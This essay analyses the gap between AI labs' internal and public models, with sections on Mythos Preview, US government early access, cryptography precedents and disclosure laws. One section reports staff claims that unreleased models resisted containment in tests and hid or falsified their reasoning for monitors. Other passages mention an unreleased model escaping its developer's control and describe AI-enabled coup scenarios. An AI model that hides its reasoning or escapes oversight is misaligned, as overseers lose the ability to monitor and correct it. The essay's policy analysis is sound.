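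### Who received Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave selected organisations access through a programme described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The launch partners were the big cloud providers Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom and Apple; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Participants were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

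The word "withheld" slightly overstates what happened, because Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

Anthropic chose the members, but the US government soon had a large influence on who could join. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reported that about 50 organisations had access by the end of April, including the National Security Agency, which both protects American systems and spies on foreign ones. Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies, but the White House objected, citing security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic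 problem* (2026). Security may not have been the administration's only concern, because the two sides had only recently begun to repair relations after Anthropic refused to let the military use its software unconditionally.

In June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of the partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name the new members, so outsiders can't check how well it kept to this criterion.

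### How large the gain in hacking was

Some people suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger to promote its model. There was a loose precedent in 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 over fears of misuse, then released it later that year without any disaster.

Epoch AI tested this suspicion against the public evidence in a June 2026 review. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model exploits flaws, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on this index, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out around the same time and was on general sale, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The gap between Mythos Preview and the best public model was therefore closer to four months than seven.

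Some testers had seen almost no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that they had often used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version that Glasswing members received was much stronger. Several of the older benchmarks were also too easy to show a difference between the models.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search had also surged because of Glasswing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The most useful test was on curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had already scanned with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's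 advantage in this work probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious, both of which save human reviewers a lot of time.

The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the model and reported a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*).

These results support Anthropic's stated reason, because the clearest gain was in writing exploits, which attackers need more than defenders do. That gain would also do the most to make exclusive access valuable to someone who wanted to misuse it.

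### Time for defenders

The argument for restricting the model is that attackers can put it to use faster than defenders can. If everyone gets a strong hacking model on the same day, attackers can start writing exploits immediately, while defenders have to confirm each flaw, write a patch, test it and persuade people to install it. An attacker also needs only one unpatched flaw. Giving defenders the model first lets them fix some of the flaws before attackers get it.

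Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. By then, its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic said that checking, reporting and patching them was now the slow part. A head start helps only to the extent that people use it to patch flaws. A list of the unpatched ones is valuable to anyone who wants to break in.

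The number of defenders with access was also small. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced tools, but about 200 partners had Mythos Preview, or at most one in a thousand. That share understates the benefit, since millions of people run software that the partners maintain.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a later way to share some of the benefit without sharing the model. Business customers can have Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scan their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't ask the model to write an exploit. This is probably the best way yet to help defenders without helping attackers, though it leaves Anthropic in control of the underlying ability.

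### A private company choosing who can defend itself

A forum essay from May 2026, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, applies Forethought's argument about exclusive access to this case. It says Anthropic seems to have behaved responsibly and calls Glasswing a good precedent for strengthening defences before release. But Anthropic decided which infrastructure deserved protection and whom to trust with a dangerous model, without agreed criteria or democratic accountability.

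The essay also describes how a small group might exploit such a model. The group would get early access, find weaknesses in politically important systems and time an attack for a disputed election or a succession crisis. The disruption would make it hard for institutions to coordinate, and the group would use its existing connections to claim authority. According to the essay, Mythos makes the first three steps more plausible. The later steps still depend on political or military allies, which a hacking model can't provide.

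One commenter replied that the restriction becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts. A unique hacking model is like the radio station in Libya in 1969, the year of Gaddafi's coup, because anyone who wants power has a reason to capture it. The commenter thought this could end only when someone powerful gained control of the company, the company tried to take power itself, or others had something as good. This makes a long gap worrying even if everyone at the company is honest. But the commenter also pointed out that people with ordinary tools can already break into important systems, and that the exploit is rarely the decisive part of an attack. Both points weaken the essay's scenario considerably.

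Another commenter expected the first AI-enabled takeovers to happen in "rogue countries". The essay's author agreed and suggested that the most vulnerable states would have weak institutions, a few computer systems that everything depends on, and poor civilian control of the army. Such governments are unlikely to be among the first admitted to a programme such as Glasswing.

The replies also raised the concern that a member could find a flaw in somebody else's software and keep it secret or sell it. Anthropic's announcement doesn't settle this, since Anthropic said only that partners would share information "to the extent they're able".

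So far the visible effect has been commercial influence. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and OpenAI was vetting security researchers for a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards. Security firms now compete partly on whether an AI company will let them use its best model. This gives AI companies power over the security industry and lets them charge for access, though it falls far short of a coup.

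Anthropic's power also turned out to have limits, though the check on it was an emergency order with no published criteria. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from using either model. Anthropic had to switch both off for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern. Amazon had warned officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). DW reported that the government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later.

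### Staff who doubt that the strongest models can be released

By November the debate had moved from one hacking model to frontier models in general. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen unnamed sources said that these models were far more powerful than the public ones, were hard to contain in tests, and sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some people wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees also told Axios they feared that executives would put profit before safety.

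Without test results, outsiders can't tell how large a gap "far more powerful" means, and worried employees are probably more likely than others to talk to a journalist. Still, so many sources are hard to dismiss, and the break-in at Hugging Face had already shown that an unreleased model could get out of its developer's control.

The danger these employees describe differs from the one that led to Glasswing. Mythos Preview was dangerous mainly because of what customers might do with it, and keeping it from them largely dealt with that. Keeping a model inside the company does much less if the model may escape its developer's control. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements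 that could slow its releases.

How a company uses a withheld model internally is a useful test of whether its caution is sincere. A company that thinks a model is too hard to control should restrict its own staff as well, as OpenAI did when it paused some internal work with GPT-6 Astra. If it keeps the model from customers but runs it day and night on its own research, its stated reason doesn't explain why it restricts only customers.

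The employees' fears could also produce a permanent gap without anyone seeking power. Some people think a solution is for the leading companies to keep their best models internal and sell products built on them. Even if every decision to withhold a model were reasonable, a few companies would end up with abilities that nobody else could check or match.

### Facts that separate the two readings

A wide gap alone should barely change anyone's estimate of a company's motives. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a company's leaders are trying to gain power illegitimately, and that 90% of companies with such leaders would have a wide gap. Suppose 60% of other companies would have one too, because they are cautious or short of computing power. A wide gap then raises the probability of a power grab from 2% to only about 3%. If the company also refuses outside testing, which perhaps 80% of companies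 with power-seeking leaders and 10% of other companies would do, the probability rises to about 20%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the two signs as independent, but it shows why other facts matter more than the gap.

Outsiders can check whether a restriction fits the company's stated reason for it. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are two configurations of one model, and Fable 5 has extra safeguards in high-risk areas such as hacking and biology. Those safeguards fit the stated reason well. But Fable 5 also passed requests about developing frontier AI to a weaker model, at first without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic made the switch visible after researchers complained. Meanwhile, Anthropic's own staff were using Mythos 5 heavily for coding and generating data.

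Anthropic's decision to limit other people's AI research while continuing its own is harder to explain as caution than anything else it did with these models. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite rule, under which the leading company could not use its best model for frontier AI work but everyone else could. He argued that the frontier would then stop advancing. That seems too strong, since rivals could use the model to overtake the leader, but the rule would prevent the leader from using its model to extend its lead.

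An end date would also help. Anthropic set none, though it promised a public report within 90 days and released a model of the same class with safeguards after two months. The commenter who raised the Libyan example pointed to Google's Project Zero, a team that normally gives software makers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. By that rule, the restriction on Mythos Preview would have ended on 6 July. The rule works for a single flaw because a patch removes the danger, but a model can keep finding new flaws. It might be better to end the restriction once any company's public model can do the same things, because the restriction would then protect almost nobody. As of December 2026, security teams still have to apply for the full hacking abilities, now through a programme with three levels of access.

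Limits on the company's own use are the weakest part of the arrangement. Anthropic's launch announcement said what partners would do with Mythos Preview but set no limits on Anthropic itself. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most of its staff's work with AI agents and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These measures are aimed at accidents and misbehaving models rather than at an executive who could order an exception.

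There was some outside oversight, but it was patchy. The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, and US officials knew about it before the announcement. But Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have asked for an external review and had not done so when Anthropic published its August risk report. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a security research centre at Georgetown University, told Axios in June that somebody should regularly assess the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter. She argued that tests tied to release are under commercial pressure to finish quickly.

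Anthropic's decision to give rivals access to Mythos is the best evidence of caution. Google, which builds competing models, was a launch partner. A company seeking an unbeatable lead in hacking would be unlikely to give its model to Google, Microsoft and the NSA. These facts make the handling of Mythos look much more like caution than a power grab. They give less assurance about what would happen if Anthropic's leaders were replaced or changed their minds.

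### False alarms and missed alarms

Some wide gaps give nobody any power. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and tests exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. Suppose one of these has a time horizon of 100 hours when the best public model has one of 20. Ten researchers test it for two weeks, decide it costs too much to run and put it aside. An indicator that recorded only ability would show a fivefold gap and wrongly signal a concentration of power.

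The suspension of Fable 5 would have caused another kind of false alarm. On 12 June the public lost one of the best models available, while Anthropic's American staff could presumably keep using it. The gap widened overnight, against Anthropic's wishes.

A narrow gap can be more worrying than a wide one. In August Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, work with agents and generating data, but which it had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the model was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than the earlier jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos. An indicator with a high threshold would not have flagged it, even though a private model in constant use for software work could drive the research feedback loop.

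Safeguards can also hide a gap. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are again the same underlying model, and they score 74.6% and 75.3% on a test of scientific research, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A general index would show almost no difference between them. But Anthropic lists only the Mythos score for its hacking tests, because Fable's safeguards intervene on those tasks.

Unequal computing power could matter more than whether a wide gap reflects a power grab or caution. If a company released its best model on the day it was finished, there would be no gap between its internal and public capabilities. But if it ran 50,000 copies on AI research while the best-funded outside group could afford 500, it would still have a hundred times as much AI labour as that group.

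An indicator could catch most of these cases if it recorded use as well as ability, such as how many people and agents rely on an internal model, how much computing power it uses and which safeguards the company has removed. The shelved prototype would then cause little concern, and Model 2 would cause more. Anthropic said its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models, so test scores alone might have missed Model 2 completely.

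## How would the gap be tracked when a government holds the stronger model?

A government can get ahead of the public by using a company's model before release, by having a special version made for secret work, or by training its own model. Tests inside companies would reveal most of a lead from early access, but less about a special version and nothing about a model the government trained itself.

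### How a government gets ahead

Early access is the best-documented way for a government to hold a stronger model than the public has. AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that on 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing office, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA) already had Claude Mythos Preview by then.

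An agency that borrows a company's model can't have a better one than the company's own staff, so the agency's gap can't be larger than the company's. But an agency with early access to several companies' models could use whichever was best at each task, which no single company can do.

In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of special versions of Claude for US national security agencies. Anthropic said these models refused less often when working with classified material and were better at languages that matter for intelligence work. Such a version might do things that the public Claude won't, even if it is no smarter. Some of its advantage would show up only on classified tasks, so only evaluators with security clearance could measure that part.

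No public evidence shows that any government has trained a model stronger than the best public ones. Companies have most of the chips and researchers needed to train one. A government could obtain these by merging companies' projects into one, though Forethought advises against this unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Such a merger would make the gap harder to track, because no independent company would be left to compare the government's model with its own.

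### The US framework in 2026

The main US plan for early access is the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to build a classified test of hacking ability, which the NSA's director uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and officials can help choose those partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

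At the current pace of progress, a 30-day head start corresponds to a time-horizon ratio of about 1.2. The government's lead over the general public could be longer, because trusted partners would get the model before the public does. If they had access two months before the public, as with Mythos Preview, the government would be three months ahead of the public, a ratio of about 1.8. This assumes that officials may use the model as well as test it. The order leaves the conditions of use to the framework.

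The 30-day period is also counted back from a planned release, so a company that doesn't plan to release a model, as with Anthropic's Model 2, might never have to decide whether to share it. Under the framework, the government could therefore get access to models before the public does but still lag behind the company.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued on 26 June that the programme was voluntary in name only. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he pointed out that the administration had cut off public access to Claude Fable 5 and then apparently asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies. Ball called this a de facto licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, not even the administration.

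OpenAI gave its strongest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, to about 20 organisations approved by the White House, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. The list was secret and nobody could apply to join it. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reported that OpenAI complied but said this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default". Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* noted that the White House had no specific legal power to block a model in the earlier dispute over Mythos Preview. Anthropic could in theory have refused, though its relations with the White House would have suffered.

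Ball's essay also argued, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that developers recover much of a model's cost in its first few months on sale, so every week of delay is expensive. Ball has since announced, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that he would build a policy team at OpenAI, one of the companies affected.

An indicator should record who asked for a restriction. Someone who looked only at release dates would have concluded that OpenAI was holding back GPT-5.6 Sol on its own initiative, when the government had asked it to.

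The administration finished the framework at the start of August and went over it with companies at the White House on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish it. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and left out open models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) added that it didn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders wouldn't learn which companies were taking part, how the government would judge models or who the trusted partners were. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that most open-source developers hadn't seen the framework and that a coalition from the left and right wanted it published.

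On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still hadn't published its framework for testing AI models. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had sued nine days earlier to obtain the framework, its legal basis and the names of participating companies (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was apparently still secret in early December.

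The public may also be losing access to test results. Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the president's order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Keeping the hacking test itself secret makes sense, since developers could train on the questions and attackers might learn from them. The dates on which the government received each model seem much harder for a rival to exploit. Those dates and the public release dates would be enough to calculate how long officials had each model before the public did.

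### What cryptography shows about secret leads

Intelligence agencies have kept technical leads hidden for years. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, did this with public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. James Ellis showed there in 1970 that this was possible in principle, Clifford Cocks found a practical method there in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. Academics later rediscovered both methods. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the equivalent of Williamson's in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced the equivalent of Cocks's in 1977. GCHQ acknowledged its earlier work only in December 1997, when it released a history that Ellis had written ten years before.

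Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for longer. It is a way of attacking a cipher by encrypting pairs of messages with a known difference and studying how that difference affects the output. Don Coppersmith, who helped design the Data Encryption Standard (DES) at IBM, wrote in 1994 that the IBM team knew of the technique by 1974 and designed DES to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept their reasons for the design secret, because explaining them would have revealed the attack and deprived the United States of an advantage. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990, at least 16 years after the IBM team learned of it.

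People who notice signs of a secret AI capability could misread them as badly as critics misread the design of the encryption standard DES. The tables DES used to scramble data protected it against an attack the critics didn't know about. Its designers had published the tables but not how they had chosen them, and the critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness there.

These cases weaken the argument that somebody would soon leak a secret lead in AI, but they aren't a representative sample. Historians know about them because people who had kept the secrets eventually described them. Some leads may still be secret, and others may have leaked so early that nobody remembers them as leads.

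The comparison with AI also fails in several ways. A frontier model is harder to hide because it needs huge data centres and a large staff, whereas a few mathematicians could work out a new cipher on paper. But an AI model can help build its successor, which Cocks's method couldn't do. Publication ended GCHQ's lead for good because anyone who read the papers could use the idea, but if the public gets a matching AI model, the government may already have the next one.

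The biggest change is who makes the discoveries. GCHQ's own employees invented its methods, but in 2026 AI companies found the important weaknesses and then told the government.

### The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

Anthropic (2026) revealed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers made these discoveries in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are keeping their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries secret, and have restricted access to the findings.

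Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described how researchers using Mythos Preview had weakened HAWK, a newer signature scheme, and found a better attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. The weaknesses disclosed in December affect algorithms in use, which is a reasonable ground for treating them differently.

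The US government now has a secret that could be valuable even if the government has no access to the models that produced it. Somebody who knew how to exploit a weakness could keep doing so until the targets changed their encryption. An indicator that only compared models would miss this kind of lead. The companies' statement doesn't address whether the NSA may use the findings for spying.

Nobody outside can calculate how long the government has been ahead, because the companies withheld the dates. The public record starts on 2 December, when the NSA announced that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting cryptography in use. The companies could give the exact dates to an independent body now, to be published once most systems have moved to safer encryption. This would require little of them and would eventually show how long the secret lasted.

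Even so, the public is much better off than it was in the 1970s. The government and companies admitted within months that a problem existed and told people how to avoid it. Both companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption, which doesn't have these weaknesses, by mid-2027 rather than several years from now. They made their discoveries independently, so a developer in another country might well find the same thing. But partial disclosure caused confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets before the companies and the administration coordinated their statements.

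### Who could see a government's lead

*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain learned of the weaknesses from the United States through classified channels. On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He wouldn't identify the algorithms, and said questions about who had made the discovery and why it was secret were "for NSA". A close ally can therefore sometimes confirm that a lead exists, but the ally depends on what the United States chooses to share and may agree to keep other details secret. An ally that can test models itself is in a stronger position, as Britain was when its AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview.

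Legislators have more formal power. US law requires the president to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed about intelligence activities, though for the most sensitive covert operations the president may limit this to eight members. Testing a company's model or using it for office work might not count as an intelligence activity. Members who learn something alarming may also be unable to explain it in public. In 2011 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned that the government was secretly stretching a surveillance law, but most people learned what they meant only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. Legislators also need staff who can tell whether an agency's test results are believable, and Forethought recommends building that expertise in the legislature as well as the executive.

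Courts can force the government to release documents, but only after somebody sues, and judges usually defer to officials about classified information. Protect Democracy's suit might reveal the framework's rules but not how capable any model is. A person harmed by a secret capability might not be able to bring a case. In 2013 the US Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because the people suing couldn't show that the government was monitoring them.

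Inspectors general, who investigate US agencies from within, can get security clearance, and they can demand records and question staff without waiting for a lawsuit. They could therefore find out which models an agency uses and who has access. But they mostly investigate waste and lawbreaking, and would need technical help to compare a secret model with a public one. They also work for the government they investigate, and President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

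Outside auditors with clearance would be better placed to take the measurements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the June order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard for covered models and decide which ones meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that another agency publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres have secure facilities and don't rely on AI developers for money, but their dependence on the government is a greater problem if they are measuring the government's own lead.

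The agencies may also lack the people to do this well. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reports that the Trump administration has cut a third of the staff at CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, which has a role in the framework. The NSA has mostly avoided such cuts but has lost much of its leadership.

Cleared auditors could still produce a public indicator without revealing secrets. Each month, they could run the strongest model available to any agency and the best public model on the same private tests, with the same computing budget. The intelligence committees would receive the full results, while the public would see only whether the ratio was below 2, between 2 and 4, or above 4. A separate, confidential log could record special versions and major discoveries such as the December weaknesses.

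The auditors would have to know about every model, and an agency could hide one from them. Allied auditors, who answer to a different government, could make hiding a model harder by testing the shared models themselves and comparing results. They would still miss a model that the United States had built in secret and shared with nobody.

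## What must developers disclose about their internal models?

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require large AI developers to give a regulator some information about the risks of their models. None of these laws requires developers to report how much better their internal models are than public ones, or how long they have been using those internal models, so a regulator may not be able to tell from the filings how large the gap is.

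### What the laws require

The main American rules are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) and the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which shares much of SB 53's wording. In Europe, the AI Act sets the duties, and a voluntary code of practice explains how companies that sign it can meet them.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
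|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Who has duties | Companies with revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations | The same, for models with some connection to New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| Does internal use trigger a duty? | Yes | Yes | Probably |
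| What the company reports | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | A safety framework, serious incidents and, for models on the market, a detailed report |
| When | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the regulator accepts | On market entry, after material changes, and within 2 to 15 days of a serious incident |
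| Who receives it | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| Could the recipient calculate the gap? | No | No, unless the office asks for more | Perhaps, if internal models need the detailed report |

The state summaries don't have to include test scores or dates. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, which links to the confidential portal for submitting them, repeats the law's wording and lists no required contents.

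Both states also define catastrophic risk in a way that leaves out most of what worries people about power concentration. A company could honestly assess every risk the laws cover without considering the one that a widening gap might indicate. The definition covers the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight", or escaping its developer's control. If an executive directed an internal model to break into a rival's computers, there would be human oversight, so the attack would probably fall outside the definition. A slow accumulation of political influence would fall outside it too.

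California's revenue threshold also exempts developers that earn little, however good their internal models become. New York's final law uses the same thresholds, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Safe Superintelligence plans to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence, so it presumably earns far less than $500 million a year and would not have to send either state a summary. A computing threshold with no revenue test would fix this, and the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invites suggestions on whom the law should cover.

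Neither state law would reveal much about a government's lead. New York's duties apply only to nongovernmental developers. California's law excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

When a company releases a new frontier model, both states do require it to publish a report that includes the release date. A restricted release probably counts, because the laws define deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use. If the report also had to give the date staff started using the model, anyone could calculate that model's calendar lag.

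### Whether European law covers internal models

The AI Act regulates companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, which may include companies whose models never leave their developer. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The Act defines putting a system into service to include supplying it for a company's "own use". Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act covers most internal models used for real work, because companies normally connect them to tools and other systems. The same recital exempts some models used purely for internal processes, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

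It is less clear what the AI Office would receive. Kwon and Casper say that for an internal-only model it would mainly get the company's safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures, because the detailed report is due only when a model goes on the market. This seems inconsistent with their reading of the recital, because if building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, doing so should also trigger the detailed report.

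The detailed report contains evaluation results, which the AI Office could compare with those of public models to measure the gap. Under the code, the report should also describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. That description could reveal the calendar lag if the company included dates. With only the framework, the office would know a company's policy but not what its models could do.

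### What the rules miss

Kwon and Casper reported in January 2026 that the American and European rules shared several weaknesses, including vague scope. Both state laws call for a company to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally", but neither defines the phrase. A company could let more and more staff rely on an experimental model without deciding that its use had become extensive.

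Internal models also change faster than the reports on them. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and adjusts every day through February. By March it could be much more capable, even though no single change met the company's own criteria for reporting. The European code requires updates when capabilities change materially, for example when a model gets new tools, but the company still judges what is material.

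The most serious weakness is that regulators have no independent way to check what developers tell them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose inspectors work at nuclear plants and see monitoring data in real time. Drug companies likewise must give the Food and Drug Administration detailed trial plans before testing a drug on people.

A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would go much further. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. With the weights, officials could run an internal model and a public one on the same tests and calculate the gap between them. But the department would first need to know that the internal model existed. The bill would also ban companies that don't comply from deploying models, but the ban applies only when a model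 leaves the developer's custody, so it wouldn't deter a company that planned to keep its model internal.

Kwon and Casper suggest several remedies, including access to the underlying test data and a duty to report once a model has used a certain amount of computing. They also mention blocking a company's public releases until it complies with rules on internal use. That penalty could widen the gap between internal and public capabilities, because the company's staff would still have the model while the public waited.

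An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publicly disclose risk assessments of their internal models. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), amendments made to address opponents' concerns replaced this requirement with confidential summaries. The amendments also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. That is about half of what one of OpenAI's heaviest internal users would spend on AI in a year at list prices. New York's maximum fine is also $1 million for a first violation, rising to $3 million for later ones.

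SB 53 gives whistleblowers only partial protection. It covers employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report either a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A wide gap is neither of these by itself, so a researcher who told California's attorney general only that the company's internal model was a year ahead of anything public would probably not be protected. The amendments also removed protection for contractors.

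### Six facts that would reveal the gap

A regulator could calculate the gap from a short form with six entries for each major internal model. The table shows what a fictional company might write in a report dated 1 March.

| Field | Example entry | Why the regulator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model identity | Model X, checkpoint 3, from a new pretraining run | To match the report to the model in daily use and to any later release |
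| First internal use | 10 January | To calculate the calendar lag |
| Comparable scores | Time horizon of 40 hours in AI research, against 20 hours for the company's public model | To calculate the capability gap |
| Test conditions | Same private tasks, tools and computing budget for both models | To rule out a gap that comes only from elicitation |
| Users and their roles | 3,000 researchers and engineers, plus 12 people with unrestricted access | To see who holds the advantage |
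| Release plans | General release on 10 May, without the strongest hacking abilities | To tell a short delay from a permanent lead |

The company's internal model has twice the time horizon of its public one, equal to 3.6 months of progress at the current rate. If the company keeps to its plan, it will release the internal model to the public four months after staff started using it. The form also shows that 12 people can do things with the model that their 3,000 colleagues can't, which a comparison of test scores alone would not reveal.

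The regulator could use the same forms to calculate the gap for the whole field. If a competitor already sold a model with a 32-hour horizon, and nobody had an internal model better than Model X, the field's ratio would be 1.25 instead of 2. This works only if every company uses the same tests. Over time, the regulator could also calculate the backward lag from old forms, without asking companies for more information.

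A company can easily report when it first used a model, but comparable scores are harder to produce. Charnock and colleagues warn that the harder tests of AI agents require a lot of computing power and careful choices of method. They expect the rest of the reporting burden to fall mostly at the start, when a company has to list its internal models, and to be fairly low after that.

New York could probably ask for these six facts without a new law. The New York Legislature authorised the new office to make rules to implement the Act, and to consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. A company might argue that scores and release plans have too little to do with catastrophic risk. The office could answer that it can't judge a model's risk assessment without knowing what the model can do.

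### What researchers want companies to disclose

The 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues is the most detailed proposal for what companies should report about internal models. It divides the information into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

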